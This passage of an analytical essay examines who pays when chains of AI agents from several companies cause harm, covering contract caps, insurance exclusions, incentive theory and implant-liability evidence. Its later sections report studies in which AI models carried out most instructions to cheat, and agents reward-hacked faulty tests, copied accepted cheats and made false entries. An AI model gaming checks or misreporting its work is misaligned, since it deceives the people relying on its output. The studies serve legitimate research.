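Contracts between companies don't bind outsiders, so the customers with goods beside the line, who never agreed to vendor A's cap, can sue vendor A in tort for all the damages the law allows. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that such contract terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

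The cap can still affect who finally pays. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss, a court put 30% of the fault on vendor A. If the customers sue vendor A directly and each party owes only its own share, vendor A pays $3 million. If the customers collect the full $10 million from the manufacturer, the manufacturer will seek that $3 million from vendor A. Vendor A will argue that the cap covers every claim between the two companies, and if the court agrees, vendor A pays $400,000.

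A rule that has victims claim against the deployer first could therefore save vendor A $2.6 million, even though its fault is the same. This is a serious weakness in holding only the deployer responsible. Lawmakers could fix it by letting victims claim against suppliers as well, or by stopping contracts from limiting what a supplier owes a deployer that has compensated a victim.

Existing law restricts disclaimers but gives commercial buyers only modest help. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm-monitoring company ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper after its dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call. New York's highest court held that the company's disclaimer and liability cap would not protect it if a jury found gross negligence. In 2025, California's highest court held that contracts cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another party. Neither rule helps a buyer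 much when a careful vendor's agent returns the wrong record.

England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 goes further by barring businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and by requiring many other exclusions in their standard terms to be reasonable. But companies can sometimes avoid the Act by choosing foreign law, and Anthropic's terms for British customers use Irish law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cognition send disputes with customers to private arbitration, so decisions about how careful a vendor must be may never become public.

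The European Union's product liability directive stops companies from limiting what they owe protected victims, but it lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software supplier whose component was defective. This could help small suppliers stay in business. It also means the supplier of the defective component may pay nothing if the victim claims against the larger manufacturer.

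### Could buyers demand better terms?

OpenAI requires customers to indemnify it for their applications, which gives some support to the Future of Life Institute's accusation that large developers push liability onto smaller companies. Small companies can also pass such terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the buyer to both the seller's terms and Anthropic's commercial terms. The *Terms of Service* of Cloudship, an agent vendor, require customers to cover claims arising from what their agents do.

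Vendor B might owe injured outsiders far more than it can recover from its model developer. If it pays the developer $30,000 a year, a cap of 12 months' fees limits its recovery to $30,000, but it may owe the outsiders millions. The institute's model bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify the largest developers, but it would apply only to catastrophes far larger than the factory's loss.

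The usual reply is that commercial buyers can look after themselves, because the standard terms are often only a starting point. At both Anysphere and Cognition, a signed order form overrides the standard agreement, so a large customer can negotiate a higher cap and write it into the order. Buyers have won better terms before. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies offering protection against copyright claims by the end of 2023.

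Wider cover may also be affordable, because a vendor can spread the cost of rare accidents through its prices. If vendor A's fault caused one $10 million loss a year among 1,000 similar factories, full cover would add only $10,000, or 2.5%, to each $400,000 contract.

But this works much better for a manufacturer spending millions than for a small firm on a monthly plan. A firm paying $200 a month would have a cap of $2,400 and is unlikely to get a vendor to rewrite the contract. Switching vendors doesn't help much if the next one has the same cap. Copyright was also an easier risk for vendors to take on, because they chose the training data and could add filters. They have less control over whether a customer connects an agent to a safety lock.

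The reply therefore seems right for large buyers and mostly wrong for small ones. The European directive does little for small business buyers, and the AI LEAD Act's ban on unreasonable limits isn't law.

### What insurance pays for

The manufacturer can insure itself against losses its suppliers won't pay for. A property policy might cover the wrecked machinery, and business-interruption cover might replace some of the lost income, unless the policy excludes damage caused by software errors. An insurer that pays can usually take over the manufacturer's claims against its suppliers, but the same caps apply, so it could recover no more than the $900,000 the manufacturer could have recovered. Everyone who buys such policies would share the rest of the cost.

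Liability insurance, which pays claims from outsiders, has become less certain to cover harm caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One lets an insurer exclude bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI from a general liability policy. If the manufacturer's policy had that exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the customers' goods. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

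Insurers worry especially about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one AI mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Fires at different factories are mostly independent, but a bad update to a popular model could affect every factory that uses it at the same time.

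Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, which lets vendors offer guarantees backed by the insurer's money. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than in an initial assessment. A vendor with a poor assessment may not get cover. Also in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, began combining insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent audits.

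These conditions give vendors some reason to build safer agents, but it is too early to know whether premiums match the real risk. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and a vendor can replace the model during the policy. Insurers may therefore reward good paperwork, or good test results from agents that are no safer in use.

Insurance priced by risk could still change what the manufacturer does. In the earlier example, switching off approvals saved $100,000 a year but added $200,000 to the expected yearly cost of a wreck. An insurer that checked the setting would need to charge about $200,000 a year more when approvals were off, so the manufacturer would do better to keep them on. If the insurer charged every factory the same premium, switching off approvals would still save the manufacturer $100,000 a year.

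Such a premium affects vendor B only if vendor B buys insurance too, or if factories pay less for cover when they use a more reliable records agent. A manufacturer could insist that vendor B carry $10 million of cover and send proof every year. American liability policies normally still pay after the insured company goes bankrupt, so that cover could be worth far more than the $500,000 from the bankruptcy. But the manufacturer would have to read the exclusions. Policies that cover technology companies for professional mistakes often exclude property damage, and if vendor B's general liability policy excluded generative AI, neither policy would pay for the wrecked line.

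## Does spread-out responsibility weaken the incentive to build aligned agents?

A supplier that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Sharing a loss among several companies might weaken their incentives too, even if each pays its share.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the general problem, known as free riding. If the members of a team share everything it produces, a member who works harder puts in all the extra effort but gets only part of the extra output, so everyone tends to do too little. The same applies to a shared loss, because a company that prevents an accident also saves money for companies that did nothing. According to Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, the problem arises when nobody can observe anything except the team's total output and the members' shares have to add up to exactly that total. A court is in much the same position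 if it can't tell who was careless and makes the companies pay exactly what the victims lost.

### Four precautions at one factory

Suppose the factory's chain has a 10% chance each year of causing its customers a $10 million loss. Four parties can each cut that chance by two percentage points for $120,000 a year. The manufacturer can require a second record, vendor A can vet the sub-agents it engages, vendor B can reject requests that lack a machine number, and lab C can train its model to flag unverified records. Each precaution prevents an expected $200,000 of losses a year, so all four are worthwhile.

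If the law splits the loss equally regardless of fault, a party that spends $120,000 on its precaution saves only $50,000, a quarter of that $200,000. So none of them acts, and each expects to pay $250,000 a year. If all four acted, each would expect to pay $170,000 a year, $120,000 for its precaution plus $50,000 for its share of the remaining loss. Changing the shares doesn't help much, because a party must bear more than 60% of the loss before its precaution saves it money, and only one of the four can bear that much.

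Holmstrom's remedy drops the requirement that the payments add up to the loss. Each of the four would pay the full $10 million after an accident, $40 million in all, with $10 million going to the customers and the rest perhaps to the state. Each precaution would then save the party responsible for it $200,000. But lab C would also owe $10 million for an accident it had done everything to prevent. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such schemes don't generally produce the right effort when the members dislike risk.

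Negligence law avoids the problem in a more familiar way, by making only careless parties pay. The table shows what carelessness would cost one party if the careless parties split the $10 million equally.

| Other careless parties | Yearly chance of the accident | This party's share | Expected yearly cost of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $10 million | $400,000 |
| One | 6% | $5 million | $300,000 |
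| Two | 8% | $3.3 million | $267,000 |
| Three | 10% | $2.5 million | $250,000 |

In every row, taking care is the cheaper option at $120,000, so each party takes care whatever it expects the others to do. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz reached a similar result for accidents with several wrongdoers in a 1989 article. If all the wrongdoers can pay, a negligence rule can lead them all to take care, but shared strict liability generally cannot.

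Half of the $400,000 in the top row is for accidents that the precaution would not have prevented. If a court left those out, the party would still face $200,000, enough to make it take the precaution.

The incentive is much easier to lose if the careless party won't pay in full or is hard to identify. With a $1 million cap, a party that alone skips its precaution faces 4% of $1 million, or $40,000, which is too little to deter it. If there is no cap but investigators have only a one-in-five chance of identifying the party, it faces $80,000, which is also too little. In this example, the party takes the precaution only if the cap is above $3 million in the first case, or the chance of identification is above 30% in the second. Vendor A's $400,000 cap is therefore too low whenever the claim comes through the manufacturer. Investigators would probably have a better than 30% chance of identifying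 the careless party after a $10 million wreck, but perhaps not after a small loss.

The example treats the precautions as independent, but a second record adds little if vendor B's agent has stopped confusing machines. If the precautions overlap a lot, the law should encourage only the cheapest one or two, and a rule that pushes all four parties to act wastes money.

The example also covers only one factory. If vendor B sells to 100 similar factories and one $120,000 improvement protects them all, then under an equal split of the loss the improvement saves vendor B $50,000 per factory, or $5 million in total. Sharing the loss therefore weakens the incentive least for improvements that serve many customers, and most for work that helps only one chain, such as checking how its agents behave together.

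The manufacturer might also solve the problem by contract. If it alone bore the loss, it would gain by paying vendor B up to $200,000 for a check that costs vendor B $120,000. This is a good economic argument for holding the deployer responsible, but the manufacturer has to know that it is getting what it paid for. It can test whether vendor B's agent rejects a request without a machine number, but it would find it much harder to verify that lab C had trained its model differently.

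### Companies that cannot pay

A company's limited assets effectively cap what it can be made to pay. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a penalty of $30,000. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause may take too little care, and may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

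Shavell also shows that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose vendor B alone would be liable for the $10 million, and the other three have taken their precautions. Under strict liability, vendor B's precaution cuts its chance of paying from 4% to 2%, which is worth $120,000 only if it has at least $6 million to lose. Under negligence, the precaution cuts that chance from 4% to zero, so it is worth $120,000 if vendor B has at least $3 million to lose.

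Insurance would fill the gap, but the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes. An insurer can easily check an approval setting, but it would have more trouble checking how thorough a vendor's tests are.

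Lawmakers could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before doing something risky, a remedy Shavell (2005) examined. A $3 million minimum would restore vendor B's incentive in the example. It would also shut out a start-up that has an excellent records agent but only $1 million in assets.

Without such a rule, big companies can pass risk to small ones. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found evidence in 1990 that when an input is risky to make, large firms prefer to buy it from small firms with few assets. A vendor could similarly leave its riskiest look-ups to a sub-agent from a company with almost no assets. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied one response, in which a manufacturer pays whatever its insolvent customer cannot. They found that this can be the best rule, but that holding only the customers liable may be better when they differ a lot or know things about their own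 use that the manufacturer doesn't.

### When a duty on one company relaxes another

A rule aimed at one company can change what its suppliers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses a level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Safety costs both companies money, and the cost climbs steeply as the level rises, but customers pay more for a safer product and the companies share the revenue.

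The table uses the model's simplest numbers, with costs and prices set to 1 and revenue split equally. A safety floor is a legal minimum level of safety.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

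Without a safety floor, a developer that invests less in safety gets a less safe product and lower revenue. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop investing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. Final safety falls only slightly, but the specialist loses nearly all its profit. In the paper's worked case, the two companies renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the developer gets about 88% of the revenue.

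Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in this simple model get part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce it. Floors on both companies can double safety and leave both richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. That may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

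The model has no accidents, victims or courts, so it doesn't test liability directly. However, a negligence standard that applied only to deployers would probably have a similar effect. If courts expected factories to verify every record but expected nothing of vendor B, vendor B could leave the checking to its customers.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a related gap in incentives among a user, the company that provides the user's agent, and an online platform where the user has an account. If users alone decide whether agents may operate their accounts, the provider invests too little in safety, because some of the benefit goes to the platform and other people. If the platform decides, it can shut the agent out after the provider has spent money adapting the agent to the platform, so the provider invests too little in general. The paper proposes certification, under which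 a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met a verifiable standard. The model covers access to accounts rather than compensation, and its simulations are only illustrative. But before any accident happens, certification rewards the company that did the safety work, so a liability cap can't weaken that reward.

### What liability did to medical implants

The best evidence on liability along a supply chain comes from American medicine. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with these implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced lawsuits around the same time, and a growing number of suppliers stopped selling to implant manufacturers.

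Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect a reaction to those products' failures. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

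The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from this liability as long as they did not help to design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided because fewer new devices reached patients.

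Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where large suppliers serve many start-ups that might go bankrupt after an accident. Lab C's position is a lot like DuPont's. If factories brought in 1% of its revenue and most of its legal risk, it might forbid industrial use. But a model developer has much more influence over an agent's behavior than a polymer supplier has over the design of a jaw implant. Liability might therefore lead lab C to build a better model, whereas DuPont could do little except leave the market.

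By contrast, other studies link greater liability to more innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability-insurance costs also spent more on research. In a 2017 paper, Galasso and Luo found less patenting of medical devices in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment.

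In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, using records on 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The effect did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the lawsuit did. Devices that firms introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

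The implant studies suggest that the effect of lawsuits depends heavily on which company in the chain is sued. Suing the maker of the faulty product delayed new devices but seems to have improved them, while suing a distant supplier mostly drove suppliers away. For the factory, this supports strong liability for vendor B and more caution about holding lab C liable. But patents and product applications are only rough measures, since a firm can file fewer patents and still make its products safer.

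### What people ask of agents

People stay honest partly for financial reasons and partly because most of them dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Delegation can make it easier to cheat without seeing oneself that way. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested this in 13 experiments.

In one experiment, 597 people watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. That fell to about 50% when they picked example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, which never required them to spell out the lie. A second experiment,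 in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

The researchers then had people write instructions for human and AI agents. Across the die-roll task and a tax-reporting task, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty did much less to stop most of the models.

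The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and no agent worked in a team. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls. People did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to in the die-roll task, and the difference in the tax task was small.

Some experiments on social behaviour are more reassuring. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, delegating decisions to a language model did not make people noticeably less considerate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* even reports an improvement, in a game where group members have to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. So delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and how they give instructions seems to matter a lot.

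Firms can make it much clearer who approved a risk by giving agents explicit rules, such as requiring two matching records before a restart. A head of operations who just tells an agent to maximise running time is pushing it towards profit. Nobody has to give the agent written permission to skip a check, and after an accident everybody can truthfully say that they never asked it to.

### Agents that cheat in company

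Responsibility is especially hard to assign when the bad behaviour comes from the group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which correct code would fail. He told them not to write code that simply produced the answer the test expected, and to report any task they could not complete.

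In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check had accepted the cheats because the code passed the tests.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them still cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent worked fairly well if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat, but when it came later, 82% cheated anyway.

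The cheating didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. All the tasks involved code, so it isn't clear whether an agent clearing safety holds would also copy another agent's shortcut.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, which would mean developers can do something about the problem. But Vaid also cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

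Suppose something similar happened in a maintenance chain. Vendor A's agent marks a machine as inspected after only reading an old report, the manufacturer's automatic check accepts the entry, and the operations agent starts making false entries too. Lab C can show that its model almost never did this when tested alone. Vendor A can say that its agent made one bad entry and the operations agent made fifty. The manufacturer can say that it bought and built agents that had passed their tests. Each statement is true, and testing any one agent alone would have missed the problem, as Vaid warns.

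### Who would pay to test the combination?

Somebody would have to test the agents together, and there are many possible combinations. If firms can choose from 10 orchestrating agents, 20 models for their in-house agents and 50 records agents, they can build 10,000 different chains. Testing them all at $500 each would cost $5 million, and the results would go out of date whenever a vendor updated its agent.

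The manufacturer is the obvious party to test its chain, because it knows which agents are in it. But it can't repair vendor A's agent, and it may not recover the cost of a fault from vendor A. The vendors could test their agents with a few popular partners, but they have little reason to pay to test a combination that only one factory uses.

Companies that know one another in advance could pay for a joint test. Suppose a $120,000 test programme would cut the chance of the $10 million loss by two percentage points, and the four parties still share the loss equally. The test would reduce each party's expected loss by $50,000, so none would buy it alone, but all would gain if they split the bill at $30,000 each. They would have to agree on this before the accident, and each might worry about creating evidence against itself. When an orchestrating agent picks its sub-agents during the job, the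 companies can't make this agreement because they don't know in advance who the other parties will be.

An insurer covering 200 factories with similar chains of agents would have a better reason to pay for testing, since one test could reduce claims from many of them. An industry body could also fund tests from its members' fees. Either could start with the combinations of agents that can do the most damage.

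### Pressure from customers and regulators

Developers have commercial as well as legal reasons to build aligned agents. An agent that ignores its user's instructions is a worse product, so developers would try to fix it even if nobody could sue them. When the buyer suffers the harm, as PocketOS did, an unreliable vendor risks losing the customer. Publicity can also push a company to act quickly, as it seems to have done with Railway.

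Liability could help where this pressure is weak. Galasso and Luo's 2024 paper reviews research in which liability is useful when customers can't see or underestimate a product's risks, and when strong competition gives firms less reason to protect their reputations. In a long chain, the public may never learn vendor B's name. Customer demand can also lead to too little safety when several companies share the revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for every increase in safety, yet without regulation the two companies supply only half the amount that would maximise their joint profit.

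Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm probably wouldn't buy an agent that lies to the firm, but it might well buy one that takes shortcuts that harm others. Customer demand should therefore do more to stop an agent from deleting its user's files than to stop it from breaking into another company's servers.

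Regulators also add pressure, and a fine on a model developer doesn't shrink because other companies were involved. Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable, but he told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Heavier liability also has a drawback, as the implant study shows. If lab C stopped allowing industrial use, factories might lose useful agents that would never have hurt anyone. But by Shavell's reasoning, companies that can't pay for the harm they cause will offer some products that cost society more than they are worth. It is good for those products to disappear, and a count of withdrawn products doesn't distinguish them from the useful ones.

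### How to measure the effect directly

No study described here measures how liability changes what companies spend on alignment. Galasso and Luo counted patents and device applications, Köbis and colleagues measured honesty when a few cents were at stake, and Vaid tested finished models. Laufer and colleagues derived their results mathematically. The claim that spread-out responsibility weakens this spending is therefore an inference from economic theory and other industries.

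Researchers could run an experiment to test whether spread-out responsibility weakens the incentive to build aligned agents. They might recruit 320 engineering teams and put them in groups of four, with each group linking its teams' four agents into a chain. Every team would get $5,000, which it could keep or spend on testing and improving its agent. The researchers would then run each chain on 1,000 tasks, some containing traps such as a record for the wrong machine, and charge the teams for the failures.

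Each of the 80 groups would work under one of four rules, assigned at random. In 20 groups, the teams would split every loss equally. In another 20, the careless teams would pay the whole loss. The other 40 would also follow the second rule, but 20 would have a low cap on payments and 20 would have incomplete logs. If the factory arithmetic is right, teams should spend much more when careless teams pay in full than under any other rule. The researchers should also test each agent alone, because teams might improve their own agents and neglect the handovers between them.

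Engineers playing for $5,000 may not behave like a company with investors and competitors, so the results would need supporting evidence from real firms. Europe's new product liability rules offer a way to gather it, because they let private individuals, but not companies, claim compensation. Researchers could compare vendors whose agents mostly put consumers at risk with vendors whose agents mostly put businesses at risk, before and after 9 December 2026. The comparison would work better for agent vendors than for model developers, which often sell the same model to both markets. Researchers would need figures for safety staff, computing time spent on tests and products withdrawn. They would also need independent tests of the agents, since a company can spend more without getting better results. Few vendors would volunteer such figures, so a regulator or a large insurer would probably have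 to demand them.
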